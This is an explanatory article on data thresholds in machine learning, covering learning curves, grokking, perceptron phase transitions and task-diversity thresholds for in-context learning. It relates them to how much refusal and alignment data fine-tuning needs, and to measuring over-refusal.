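# Data thresholds for generalization in machine learning and alignment

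## What a data threshold is and how one is measured

A data threshold is an amount or variety of training data below which a machine-learning model does not generalize a behavior and above which it does. The idea has roots in statistical physics and in the study of small neural networks, where a modest increase in data can take a network from guessing to solving its task. In AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, the question is how many examples of good behavior a model needs before it behaves well in cases it was not trained on.

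### Training data, test data and memorizing

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the answers in a set of examples, the training data. Developers then score the network on test data, which are examples they held back from training. The network has generalized if it does well on the test data, and memorized if it does well only on the training data.

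A single right answer doesn't show whether a model has learned a memorizing solution or a general one. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model whose training data include the question "What is 2^100?" and its 31-digit answer. If the model later produces the number, it may have stored the digits, or it may be able to do the arithmetic. Morris and colleagues therefore separate what they call unintended memorization, the information a model holds about a particular dataset, from generalization, the information it holds about the process that generated the data.

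A network can score perfectly on its training data by memorizing it, so a perfect score is not evidence that it has learned a rule. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) trained small networks on random labels, which have no rule connecting them to the inputs and can only be memorized. On the smaller datasets, the networks memorized nearly every label.

Developers train language models, the networks behind chatbots, in two broad stages. In pretraining, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they feed a model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months to produce a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then adapts the base model, often through supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on a dataset chosen for a purpose. Fine-tuning starts from a network that has already been trained, which is one reason to be careful about applying thresholds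 found in small networks trained from scratch.

Alignment data are examples or documents that teach a model how to behave. Refusals of harmful requests are a convenient case because they are easy to count. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) paired each harmful request with one of 20 stock refusals, such as "I can't assist with that", and added two harmless requests for every harmful one. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a Brazilian-Portuguese model, was trained on 1,539 refusals and 280 examples of helping with harmless requests, plus general data. The helpful examples were meant to keep it from becoming a "blind refuser". A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful test requests, so any test of refusal must also check for over-refusal, which is refusing harmless requests.

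Some developers have moved away from plain refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained o3 with refusal training and the later GPT-5 Thinking with "safe-completion" training, which focuses on whether the answer itself is safe. Both kinds of training raise the same question of how much data a model needs to generalize.

### Curves over data, time and size

A learning curve plots performance on unseen data against the number of training examples. In *The Shape of Learning Curves*, Viering and Loog (2021) define it using a learning algorithm A, a random training set S_n of n examples, and the trained model's expected error R on new cases. The curve is the average of R(A(S_n)) over many random draws of S_n, plotted against n. They average because a single training set can give a result far from typical.

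To draw such a curve for refusals, a researcher would choose several dataset sizes, fine-tune a fresh copy of the same base model at each size, and score every copy on the same unseen harmful requests. The researcher would then repeat this with new samples and new seeds (a seed is the random number that fixes a run's starting weights and data order). Viering and Loog also recommend re-tuning the training settings at each size, since the best settings can depend heavily on n. All these runs are expensive with a large model, so few people will want to pay for them.

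Many researchers also use "learning curve" for a plot of performance against training time, which Viering and Loog call a training curve. Training curves can jump too. In grokking, for instance, a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training examples. The effects of training time and dataset size are easy to confuse because the two interact. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that, in models trained to generate Wikipedia text, training loss and validation loss (the error on held-back text) fell together at first, then diverged when the models began to copy their training text. The number of training steps before copying began was proportional to the size of the training set. If a researcher stopped every run at the same step, the models with small datasets would be copying and the models with large ones would not. This would look like a data threshold, but its position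 would depend on when the researcher stopped training. A researcher can check for this by doubling the training time. If the threshold moves, time is part of the explanation.

A third kind of plot, used to show emergent abilities, has model size on the horizontal axis. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes these abilities as present in larger models but not in smaller ones. The effect of data is harder to isolate in these plots because developers usually train larger models on more data. Training compute, a common stand-in for size, is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, so a jump in a plot against compute could come from either factor. A jump in any of these plots is a data threshold only if the researcher varied the data and held everything else fixed.

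### Where the threshold lies and how sharp it is

A threshold expressed as a number of distinct training examples, or as a fraction of all possible examples, is called the critical dataset size. One natural choice is the amount of data that gives 50% success. The transition width measures how abruptly success rises. It is the factor by which the data must grow to raise success from 10% to 90%, so a small width means a sharp threshold.

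A simple formula shows how the two quantities fit together:

success = 1 / (1 + (n*/n)^k)

Here n is the number of training examples, n* is the number that gives 50% success, and k sets the steepness. Biochemists know this curve as the Hill function, which, as *Ultrasensitive response motifs* recounts, began as a description of how oxygen binds to haemoglobin. To find the width, set success to 90%. Then (n*/n)^k must equal 1/9, so n = n* × 9^(1/k). Setting success to 10% gives n = n* / 9^(1/k). Dividing the first amount by the second leaves

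width = 81^(1/k)

and n* has dropped out, so position and sharpness are independent. With n* at 1,000 examples:

| k | Examples for 10% success | Examples for 90% success | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | 9,000 | 81 |
| 2 | 333 | 3,000 | 9 |
| 4 | 577 | 1,732 | 3 |
| 8 | 760 | 1,316 | about 1.7 |

The steepness can also be calculated from the width. *Effect of magnitude and variability of energy of activation*, a study of biochemical switches, does this from the measured 10% and 90% points, using k = ln 81 / ln(width).

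A real curve may start above zero or level off below one. A base model may refuse some harmful requests before it has seen any alignment data, and a fine-tuned model may level off at 85%. The fine-tuned model's curve then never reaches 90%, so its width is undefined until the researcher rescales the curve between its floor and its ceiling. In *LCDB 1.1*, a large database of learning curves, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) fitted a four-parameter version of the formula that allows for this, (ab + cx^d)/(b + x^d), where a is the floor and c the ceiling. With a = 0 and c = 1 it reduces to the formula above. It fits sudden improvements well, but it cannot fit a curve that gets worse with more data before it recovers.

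*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains that a sharp transition can separate a learnable regime from an unlearnable one in idealized models that physicists can solve exactly, where the number of examples and the size of the problem both go to infinity at a fixed ratio. Viering and Loog build a finite example with 100 input features, of which 99 are pure noise and one is weakly related to the answer. The error rate of a standard linear classifier changes abruptly at 100 training examples. They also cite the physicists Sompolinsky and Opper, who expected the sharp transitions of theory to become more gradual in real settings.

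Yan and colleagues found abrupt improvements when they trained a small neural network on real tabular datasets. They identified these cases by eye, and the jumps consistently disappeared when they rescaled the input features. In these cases, at least, the threshold depended on feature scaling as well as the data.

A reported threshold is hard to interpret without its definition. Some researchers, for example, find the critical dataset size by comparing two learners instead of using a 50% cutoff. *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) compared networks with simplified versions of themselves that cannot learn new internal features. On two families of artificial functions, the full networks outperformed the simplified ones by orders of magnitude from about 1,000 examples. On a standard set of small photographs, the two performed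 about equally until about 10,000 examples.

### How a coarse grid makes a step

Nobody trains a model at every dataset size. Researchers choose a grid of sizes, and its spacing limits what they can see. Take a gentle curve (k = 2) and a steep one (k = 8), both with n* at 1,000:

| Training examples | Success, k = 2 | Success, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0% |
| 250 | 6% | 0% |
| 500 | 20% | 0.4% |
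| 1,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 80% | 99.6% |
| 4,000 | 94% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 100% |

A researcher who trains only at 100 and 10,000 examples sees near-total failure followed by near-total success in both columns, so even the gentle curve looks like a step. More generally, if success is below 10% at one size and above 90% at the next size up, the researcher can conclude only that the width is smaller than the ratio of the two sizes. If the sizes are ten times apart, k could be 2 or 50.

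Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) argue in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* that a smooth but fast-rising curve can look discontinuous when it is drawn from only five models spread over many orders of magnitude in scale. When they pooled dozens of public models, they saw smooth curves in several abilities that earlier work had labeled emergent.

Coarse grids can also hide irregularities in a curve. Yan and colleagues placed their dataset sizes about 9% apart, four times as densely as an earlier version of the database, and found irregular shapes in about 14% of curves, almost twice the earlier estimates. Studies of alignment data rarely use grids nearly that fine. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) used safety sets of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 examples and found that three ways of writing refusals ranked the same at every size. Those sizes span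 only a factor of eight, so a curve with k = 2, which has a width of nine, would not fit within them.

### What counts as success

An all-or-nothing metric, such as exact match, gives no credit for a partly right answer. A continuous metric, such as the probability assigned to the right answer, captures partial progress, so the same set of models can appear to improve suddenly on the first metric and gradually on the second.

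Researchers measuring refusal must also choose whether to score if the model refused or if its answer was harmful. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) applied both scores to the same models after each pass through their fine-tuning data. The models generally complied more often than they gave harmful answers, because they often gave safe answers without refusing. The two scores could therefore give different data thresholds.

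The choice of test requests matters as much. Alignment coverage is the range of topics, situations and languages that the alignment data represent. Two thousand English refusals about weapons have less coverage than two hundred refusals spread over many subjects and languages. Safety learned mainly from English does not transfer reliably to other languages, according to *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026). A request that a model refuses in English may get a harmful answer in translation, especially in a language with little text in the pretraining data. A developer who tests only in English could therefore conclude that a model has passed its threshold when it has not passed in other languages.

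### Four views, and why a developer should care

There are four main views of data thresholds, and they do not all exclude one another:

- The learner switches to a different solution once the data outgrow what it can easily memorize, so the threshold is real.
- The metric creates the jump, because an all-or-nothing score conceals steady improvement until the improvement is nearly complete.
- Each training run either succeeds or fails, partly by luck of the seed, and more data gradually shift the odds.
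- Alignment needs few examples, because pretraining has already done most of the work and fine-tuning only has to bring it out.

These explanations lead to different spending decisions. If the learner switches solutions at the threshold, a developer who stops just short of it has paid for data that brings almost no benefit. If the threshold comes from the metric, a cheap pilot with a continuous score should show progress early. If more data changes the odds that a training run succeeds, the developer has reason to train several seeds before judging a dataset too small. If the model already learned most of what it needs in pretraining, money is better spent on more varied examples than on a larger number of them.

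Collecting far too much data can also cause problems. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that extra safety examples brought diminishing gains while over-refusal rose noticeably. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* kept the refusals fixed and varied only the share of general data, from 10% to 60%. Safety on unseen requests held with up to 30% general data and weakened from 40%, while over-refusal kept falling until 50%, so no single share was best for both. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that a single safety example was enough to repair models that had lost their safety training through harmful fine-tuning, though repairing a behavior may be easier than teaching it for the first time.

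How far a learned behavior generalizes matters more as a developer has to cover more behaviors, domains and languages. For example, 10 behaviors in 20 domains and 60 languages make 12,000 combinations. If each combination has its own threshold of 1,000 examples, the developer needs 12 million examples. That number falls to 200,000 if a behavior learned in one language carries over to the other 59.

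## The view that thresholds are real because the learner changes its solution

If each added example makes the training data harder to memorize but does not make the general rule harder to learn, then above some amount of data, training should produce the general rule. This threshold would come from the learning itself, so changing the metric would not remove it. Physicists found the clearest example in a network simple enough to analyze exactly.

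### The perceptron's jump

The perceptron is the simplest neural network. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the total. *Phase transitions of neural networks* (Kinzel, 1997) describes how physicists study learning with two perceptrons: a teacher, whose weights are fixed, and a student, which adjusts its weights to reproduce the teacher's outputs on random inputs. The student has generalized if its outputs also match the teacher's on new inputs.

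If each weight in a large network can only be +1 or −1, the student's error declines gradually as examples are added, then drops to zero in a single jump. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) puts this jump at about 1.245 examples per weight. Physicists first derived the jump with a method that lacked a mathematical proof. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues, 2017) later supplied a proof and put the jump at 1.249. It also showed that the error falls smoothly when the weights can take any value and are drawn from a bell curve.

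Each example rules out every student that gets it wrong. Below the jump, exponentially many students still fit all the examples, and above it only an exact copy of the teacher does. Kinzel describes a competition between training error and entropy, where entropy measures the number of candidate students.

A rough count shows why this competition ends in a jump. Sort the students by the share of weights they have in common with the teacher. A student that shares 75% of them disagrees with the teacher on a third of all inputs, so each example rules out about a third of that group. After n examples, the average number left in a group is

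students left = students at the start × (1 − error)^n

The error is arccos(R)/π, where R is the share of weights in common minus the share that differ. Setting the number left to one gives the amount of data that eliminates each group. For 1,000 weights:

| Weights shared with the teacher | Students in the group | Error on new inputs | Examples that eliminate the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 10^299 | 50% | 1,000 |
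| 75% | about 10^243 | 33% | 1,380 |
| 85% | about 10^182 | 25% | 1,440 |
| 95% | about 10^85 | 14% | 1,260 |
| 99% | about 10^23 | 6% | 820 |

Students that share half their weights with the teacher are the most numerous, but they also make the most mistakes. Those that share 99% make few mistakes, but there are so few of them that the data eliminate them even sooner. The last group to go shares about 85%. When it disappears, no closer group remains to take its place, and the error falls from a sizeable value straight to zero. (The count gives 1,440 examples instead of 1,245 because it averages over all possible training sets, and a few unusual sets that leave a huge number of students pull the average up.)

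There is no such gap when the weights are continuous. However many examples there are, some students are close enough to the teacher to have made no mistakes yet, and the students that remain error-free are steadily closer to the teacher as the data grow.

*The Dynamics of a Genetic Algorithm for a Simple Learning Problem* points out that a search algorithm may fail to find the teacher even when the data identify it uniquely. The efficient algorithm that Barbier and colleagues studied needs about 1.493 examples per weight. In *Statistical mechanics of continual learning* (2022), the learner adjusts a continuous distribution over the binary weights instead of the weights themselves, and the transition becomes gradual and moves to about 1.7. For a small two-layer network with binary weights, *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) puts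 the jump at 1.54 in principle and at 1.99 for an efficient algorithm. The data therefore put a lower limit on the threshold, but the learning method determines how far above that limit the actual threshold lies and can determine whether there is a jump at all.

### Grokking and the critical fraction

The best-known thresholds in trained networks come from arithmetic tasks. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, to fill in missing entries in mathematical tables. One table was addition modulo 97, in which totals wrap around after 96 as hours do on a clock. It has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries. They trained the network on a random fraction of each table and tested it on the rest. Every number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn that 5 comes after 4 only from the entries.

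A network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97 fitted the training entries in under 1,000 steps. It showed almost no sign of generalizing for the first 100,000 steps, and its test accuracy approached 100% only after close to a million.

This delay, which they named grokking, depends heavily on the amount of data. When Power and colleagues trained on around 25–30% of a table of ways to rearrange five objects, removing one percentage point of the table raised the median time to generalize by 40–50%. At that rate, removing five points multiplies the time by five to eight. A run with a fixed number of steps will therefore fail to generalize when the training data falls below some fraction of the table, even if it would have succeeded with more steps. One operation, x³ + xy² + y, never generalized within the step limit, even with 95% of its table.

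Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, explained why there should be a lower limit on the amount of training data needed, even with unlimited training time. Their simplified network gives each number a position in space, adds the positions of the two inputs, and computes an answer from the sum. Suppose the training data include both 6 + 8 = 14 and 5 + 9 = 14. In the idealized version of the network, where each answer corresponds to a single point, the positions of 6 and 8 must have the same sum as those of 5 and 9.

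Every match of this kind is an equation that the positions have to satisfy. With ten numbers, eight independent equations force the positions to be equally spaced along a line, leaving only the starting point and the spacing free. A network with that arrangement can answer sums that were not in its training data. With fewer equations, other arrangements also fit the training data, so the data don't determine the right one.

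Liu and colleagues calculated how often a random training set supplies enough equations. The probability rose steeply when the set contained around 40% of the 55 possible sums, or about 22. Trained networks began to find the even spacing at about the same fraction. As with the perceptron, enough data eliminate every candidate except the general solution.

A steep curve for one small table could still be a gradual change. Physicists distinguish a gradual change from a true transition by enlarging the system, because a true transition keeps getting sharper as the system grows. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to modular addition, using tables of many sizes and 50 seeds per combination of table size and training fraction. The change sharpened as the tables grew, centering on about 39% of the entries in a first sweep and 42%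 in a finer one. A model in which the change stays gradual at every size fitted the results much worse. The paper measured how concentrated the network's internal activity was in five main directions, so the result does not rest on an all-or-nothing score. However, every run stopped at 40,000 steps, and the boundary might be lower with longer training.

### Why more data favors the general rule

Liu and colleagues explain when the data determine the general solution. It is less obvious why a network that has already memorized its training data would move to another solution that fits the data equally well.

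Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the change of solution to weight decay, a standard part of training that continually shrinks the weights. Once a network gets its training examples right, it can still reduce its error by giving the same answers with more confidence. That takes larger weights, but weight decay keeps shrinking them. Over time, training therefore strengthens whichever solution reaches a given confidence with smaller weights, which Varma and colleagues call the more efficient solution.

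A memorizing solution has to store something for every example, so the weight it needs grows with the dataset. A general rule already covers new examples, so its cost stays fixed. Take an invented case in which memorizing costs 2 units of weight per example and the general rule costs 600 units in total:

| Training examples | Cost of memorizing | Cost of the general rule | Cheaper solution |
|---|---|---|---|
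| 100 | 200 | 600 | memorizing |
| 200 | 400 | 600 | memorizing |
| 300 | 600 | 600 | neither |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 600 | general rule |

The critical dataset size is 300. More generally, if memorizing costs m units per example and the rule costs G units, the costs are equal when m × n = G, so

n* = G / m

A more complicated rule raises the critical size n*, and examples that are harder to memorize lower it. Doubling weight decay doubles the penalty on both solutions, so n* stays the same.

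Grokking also requires the network to learn to memorize faster than it learns the rule. With 1,000 examples, it first reaches the 2,000-unit memorizing solution and only later the 600-unit solution that uses the rule, whose circuit builds up gradually in the meantime. In a simulation where both solutions were equally quick to learn, the delay disappeared. A critical dataset size can therefore exist in a task that shows no grokking.

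The account led Varma and colleagues to predict two behaviors that they believed nobody had reported before:

- **Ungrokking.** If a network has learned the rule from 1,000 examples and then continues training on only 200 of them, memorizing becomes the cheaper solution (400 units against 600). The network should go back to memorizing and lose its ability to generalize.
- **Semi-grokking.** Near 300 examples the two solutions cost about the same. The network may end up with a mixture of both, and its test accuracy would then rise late and stop partway.

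They tested the account on addition modulo 113, whose table has 12,769 entries. They first measured separately how large the weights had to be for memorizing and for using the rule. Networks trained on random labels, which could only memorize, needed larger weights as the dataset grew. Networks that had learned the rule needed equally large weights at every dataset size, although weight sizes varied considerably between seeds.

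In the ungrokking experiments, networks trained on the whole table were then trained further on only a small part of it. Final test accuracy fell from high to nearly zero over a narrow range of dataset sizes, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. This is the best evidence for the view that the learner changes its solution. A network that fails to grok may just need more time, but these networks already had the general solution and lost it when the data fell below the critical size.

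The evidence for semi-grokking is weaker. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 entries, slightly above their estimate of the critical size, and at least six ended with middling accuracy. Many others stayed near that level for millions of passes through the data before generalizing fully, and the researchers suspect that many of the six would also have done so with longer training.

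Those 1,500 entries are only 12% of the table, far below the 39–42% that Bi and colleagues found for the same kind of task. The networks and training settings differ, but the time limit probably accounts for some of the gap. It may also explain why Power and colleagues found that adding weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to training, while Varma and colleagues found that its strength made no difference. Weight decay speeds up grokking, and Power and colleagues stopped training after 100,000 steps, whereas Varma and colleagues measured where networks eventually settled.

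Varma and colleagues acknowledge that networks can grok without weight decay, though more slowly, so something else must also favor the general solution. A second limitation, more important for alignment, is that the transition is sharp only because modular addition has no solutions between memorizing everything and knowing the whole rule. A model learning to refuse harmful requests could learn many partial rules. It might first learn to refuse requests that mention bombs, then requests about weapons, then requests that could lead to violence. If these rules required 100, 300 and 600 units, training would start to favor each at a different dataset size, and the overall curve could be gradual.

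### Smoother thresholds in language data

Grokking has been hard to produce outside arithmetic. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports it for film reviews, molecules and images of handwritten digits, but only with a non-standard setup, and the effect was weaker than in arithmetic.

Zhu, Fu and colleagues adapted that setup to one-layer transformers that classify reviews as positive or negative in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024). They multiplied the networks' starting weights by ten and kept weight decay weak, which delays generalization enough to make it visible. On IMDB film reviews, a network fitted its training data while its accuracy on new reviews was still at chance (50%). After about 350,000 steps, that accuracy jumped to about 87%.

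The jump occurred over training time. When Zhu and colleagues varied the number of reviews instead, they still identified a critical dataset size, but the change was more gradual. Accuracy on new IMDB reviews rose from about 67% with too little data to about 80%. With Yelp reviews, using a tenth of the data lowered accuracy by only about five percentage points, which is hard to call a threshold.

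They suggest that language datasets are larger to begin with and that language needs messier internal representations than arithmetic does. Partial rules would have the same effect. A network can classify many reviews correctly once it has learned that "awful" suggests a negative review, long before it can handle sarcasm.

The critical size also grew with the model. Zhu and colleagues tested networks from 16 to 256 units wide, and the wider ones needed a larger share of the IMDB reviews to reach the same accuracy. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) reports the opposite for modular addition, where larger networks generalized from less data. A network can also be too small to grok at all. Zhu and colleagues note that large language models normally do better than small ones on the same amount of data, and they suspect their artificial setup is partly responsible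 for the reversal. Neither result is a sound basis for estimating how much alignment data a larger model will need.

They also trained a one-layer network on a medical question-answering task from a collection of written instructions and again found a critical size. The task's data resemble the data that developers use to fine-tune chatbots, but this network, like the earlier ones, was trained from scratch.

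### Getting below the threshold with a teacher

The critical dataset size appears to depend on the training method as well as the data. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) used distillation, in which a student network learns from the probabilities that a teacher network gives to each possible answer. Their teacher had already grokked addition modulo 113 from 35% of the table. The student had to learn addition modulo 107 from 20% of its table, about 2,290 entries. Networks trained from scratch on that 20% did not generalize within 30,000 iterations, but students with a teacher generalized quickly.

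The result may still be consistent with a data threshold, because the teacher's probabilities contain information from its own, larger training set. The student therefore learns from more information than 2,290 correct answers provide, and its effective dataset may be above the critical size.

The other explanation is that 20% was enough, and the networks without a teacher had too little time or unsuitable settings. The results in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) make this plausible. Manir and Rupa trained networks on 20% of the table for addition modulo 97, a similar task with only 1,882 training entries. In one comparison with well-chosen settings, all ten networks grokked, after between 32,000 and 80,000 steps. With a limit of 30,000 steps, all ten would have been counted as failures. These step counts are not strictly comparable with those of Singh and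 colleagues, who used an error function that speeds up grokking. But Zhu and colleagues also saw full generalization on addition modulo 113 from 2,000 entries, or 16% of the table. Together with Varma and colleagues' even lower estimate, these results make it unlikely that networks need more than 20% of the table to generalize.

Manir and Rupa also show how much depends on the settings. With the same 1,882 entries and the same type of network, they changed only the strength of weight decay:

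| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | memorized but never generalized |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | generalized after nearly 400,000 steps |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | average delay of 220,000 steps |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | average delay of about 25,000 steps |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 | failed even to memorize |

A researcher who used only the first setting might conclude that 20% of the table is below the threshold, while one who used the fourth would conclude that it is above. A critical dataset size therefore depends on the data, the learner and the training time. The lower limit that Liu and colleagues calculated, below which more than one solution fits, depends only on the data.

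Singh and colleagues also argue against explanations of grokking based on shrinking weights, because the weights kept growing in their successful runs. Manir and Rupa found that five networks of equal width, with different designs and settings, all grokked when their average weight had shrunk to a similar value. Both observations could hold, since a teacher's answers may push a student toward the general rule directly and make weight decay less necessary.

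In another experiment, closer to how developers align language models, Singh and colleagues took a network that had grokked addition modulo 113 and continued training it on addition modulo 107. It learned the new task quickly but forgot the old one unless they used distillation. A network that already has most of a solution may need much less data to adapt it, so thresholds for networks trained from scratch could greatly overstate how much data fine-tuning requires.

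### Grokking-like delays in pretraining

The networks in the arithmetic experiments were trained on thousands of passes through a small dataset, whereas language model pretraining typically makes about one pass through a huge dataset. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking during pretraining in ten saved versions, or checkpoints, of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion weights.

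Li and colleagues had to redefine both memorization and generalization. They counted a training text as memorized once the model's error on it became low and stayed low. To measure generalization, they lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions, then scored it on tests of math, coding, common sense and specialist knowledge. Scores began to improve steadily only after the model had memorized enough texts in the same domain, and math and coding required many more memorized texts than the other two. They call this "local" grokking because different groups of texts went through the process at different times.

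Some of the sharpness in Li and colleagues' curves comes from their analysis. They grouped test questions by the checkpoint at which the model's answers became consistently right, so each group's accuracy was bound to rise at about that point. Their definition of memorization is also loose. As they point out, the error on a text can settle before the model has trained on it, because the text resembles earlier ones. That would have counted as generalization in the arithmetic experiments.

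Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, also object that the fine-tuning may have contributed to the effect and that Li and colleagues had no separate validation set. They pretrained their own small models, with 35 to 130 million weights, and tested them on pairs of sentences such as "The mushroom went bad" and "The mushroom gone bad". A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The researchers then searched the pretraining text for the key phrase in each pair. They treated pairs whose phrase appeared word for word as training examples and the rest as test examples.

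For five grammatical patterns, the main model reached 80% accuracy on the pairs with familiar phrases 100 to 900 steps before it did on the other pairs. Random splits of the same size did not reproduce the lag. A continuous metric, the difference in log-probability between the two sentences in each pair, generally rose over the same period as accuracy.

This is more careful evidence of a delay, but the five patterns were selected. Muckatira and colleagues started with 67, removed those that were too easy, too hard or unsuitable for the method, and then dropped one of the remaining six because it showed no lag. Phrases that appear word for word in the pretraining text probably also contain more common words, which could by itself make those pairs easier. A model that has never seen "the mushroom went" has still seen thousands of other past-tense verbs, so the test pairs are much less new to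 it than an unseen entry in an arithmetic table.

One-pass pretraining also lacks most of the conditions that produced grokking. The model has no small, fixed set of examples to memorize completely. Its training error never gets close to zero, so there is no long period in which weight decay is the main force changing the network. The delays are also far shorter. In the division experiment, test accuracy took about 1,000 times as long as training accuracy, while the grammar lags all fall within the first 2,000 steps of pretraining. Varma and colleagues' efficiency argument could still apply in a weaker form, since memorizing becomes less efficient with every new text. The model might then switch to the general rule without first memorizing everything.

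Each step of one-pass training uses new text, so a lag in steps is also a lag in data, and neither pretraining study can separate the two. To find a data threshold for a grammatical pattern, a researcher would have to pretrain separate models on text with, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples of it, keeping the total amount of text and the number of steps the same.

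## Task variety as the quantity with a threshold: in-context learning and instruction following

The effects of data and training time are easier to separate with artificial tasks than in pretraining, because researchers can vary the number of distinct tasks while keeping the total number of examples fixed. In several such experiments, task diversity (the number of distinct tasks in the training data) determined whether a model could handle new tasks, and more examples of the same few tasks did not help.

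### How in-context learning begins

Language models can do a new task from examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. For example, a prompt might give three English words with their Italian translations, then a fourth English word for the model to translate.

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues attributed in-context learning mainly to induction heads, parts of a transformer that continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and A appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B next. These heads form abruptly, early in pretraining. The same year, Chan and colleagues used image classification to study which data favor in-context learning over storing answers in the weights. Models learned in context more when similar items came in clusters, examples of the same class varied, and class membership changed.

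Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the amount of text needed is not fixed. It depends on the batch size B (the number of passages the model processes before each update) and the passage length C:

tokens needed ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

With passages of 1,024 tokens, that gives about 46 million tokens for batches of 16 and 410 million for batches of 512. Model size made no significant difference. The content of the text mattered more. No induction heads formed when passages were 16 tokens or shorter, or when only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair of tokens. Aoyama and colleagues also cite later work by Yin and Steinhardt, who found that a different set of heads does most of the learning from examples in a prompt.

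### Recalling known tasks or solving new ones

The best-known threshold in task diversity comes from Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights. To make an example, they drew eight random numbers, multiplied each by its weight, and added up the products plus some noise to get the answer. A prompt contained up to 16 examples of one task, and a transformer had to predict each answer from its eight numbers and the examples before it.

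The base model had eight layers and was trained on 128 million prompts. Each prompt used one of M tasks, fixed before training, with new inputs and new noise. The total number of prompts stayed the same as M increased, so the model got fewer prompts per task.

They compared the model with two reference predictors:

- **The recall predictor** knows the M training tasks. It checks how well each one fits the examples in the prompt, then averages their weights. A task with total squared error E gets influence proportional to exp(−E / 2σ²), where σ² is the variance of the noise (0.25 here).
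- **Ridge regression** knows none of the tasks. It finds the weights that best fit the examples, with a slight pull toward zero: w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X holds the inputs, y the answers, and I is the identity matrix.

In an invented example, each task has a single weight. The training tasks have weights 1 and 4, and a prompt comes from a new task with weight 2. Suppose the squared inputs add up to 8 and the noise is zero. The first training task has a total squared error of 8 on the prompt and the second has 32, so the recall predictor gives the first nearly all the influence and predicts as if the weight were 1. Ridge regression estimates the weight as 16 / 8.25 = 1.94.

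Recall gives the lowest possible error on the training tasks, while ridge regression gives the lowest possible error on new ones. Training minimizes error only on the training tasks, so a model that behaves like ridge regression has a slightly higher training error than recall would give. In grokking, by contrast, the memorizing and general solutions both fit the training data.

Raventós and colleagues found three ranges:

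| Training tasks (M) | Performance on new tasks | Effect of more data per task |
|---|---|---|
| up to about 64 (2^6) | like recall, far worse than ridge | closer to recall |
| about 1,000 to 16,000 (2^10 to 2^14) | between the two | closer to recall |
| above about 33,000 (2^15) | like ridge | closer to ridge |

They define the threshold by the last column. At each M, they doubled and then quadrupled the number of prompts per task. The extra data moved the model's predictions away from ridge regression below the threshold and toward it above. The direction changed between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks, including when they doubled the training steps instead of the batch size. For a smaller model with four layers, it changed at about 2^11.5, or 2,900 tasks.

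This unusual definition affects how sharp the threshold looks. Error on new tasks fell gradually as M rose from about 64 to about 33,000, a factor of roughly 500, so a plot of performance against M has no step. The argument for a sharp threshold is an extrapolation. If more data pushes models below the threshold toward recall and models above it toward ridge regression, the gradual slope should steepen as data grow and become a jump with unlimited data per task. An advantage of this definition is that its metric, the squared difference between two sets of predictions, is continuous, so the threshold can't be an artifact of all-or-nothing scoring.

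They also tested two simpler explanations. One is that models above the threshold had too little training to reach recall, but training the small model for four times as long did not move the threshold. The other is that a transformer stores many tasks imprecisely, and this imprecision happens to help on new tasks. They gave the recall predictor the most helpful amount of imprecision, and the transformer still beat it.

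Several settings moved the threshold:

- Stronger weight decay lowered it, though models then performed worse.
- More layers or a wider network raised it for the small model. Widening the base model had no effect.
- More weights per task raised it roughly in proportion, from about 2^14 tasks with 8 weights to 2^15 with 16 and 2^16 with 32. (These runs used a larger model.)

The last result is encouraging for anyone covering a wide range of behaviors, because the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of weights.

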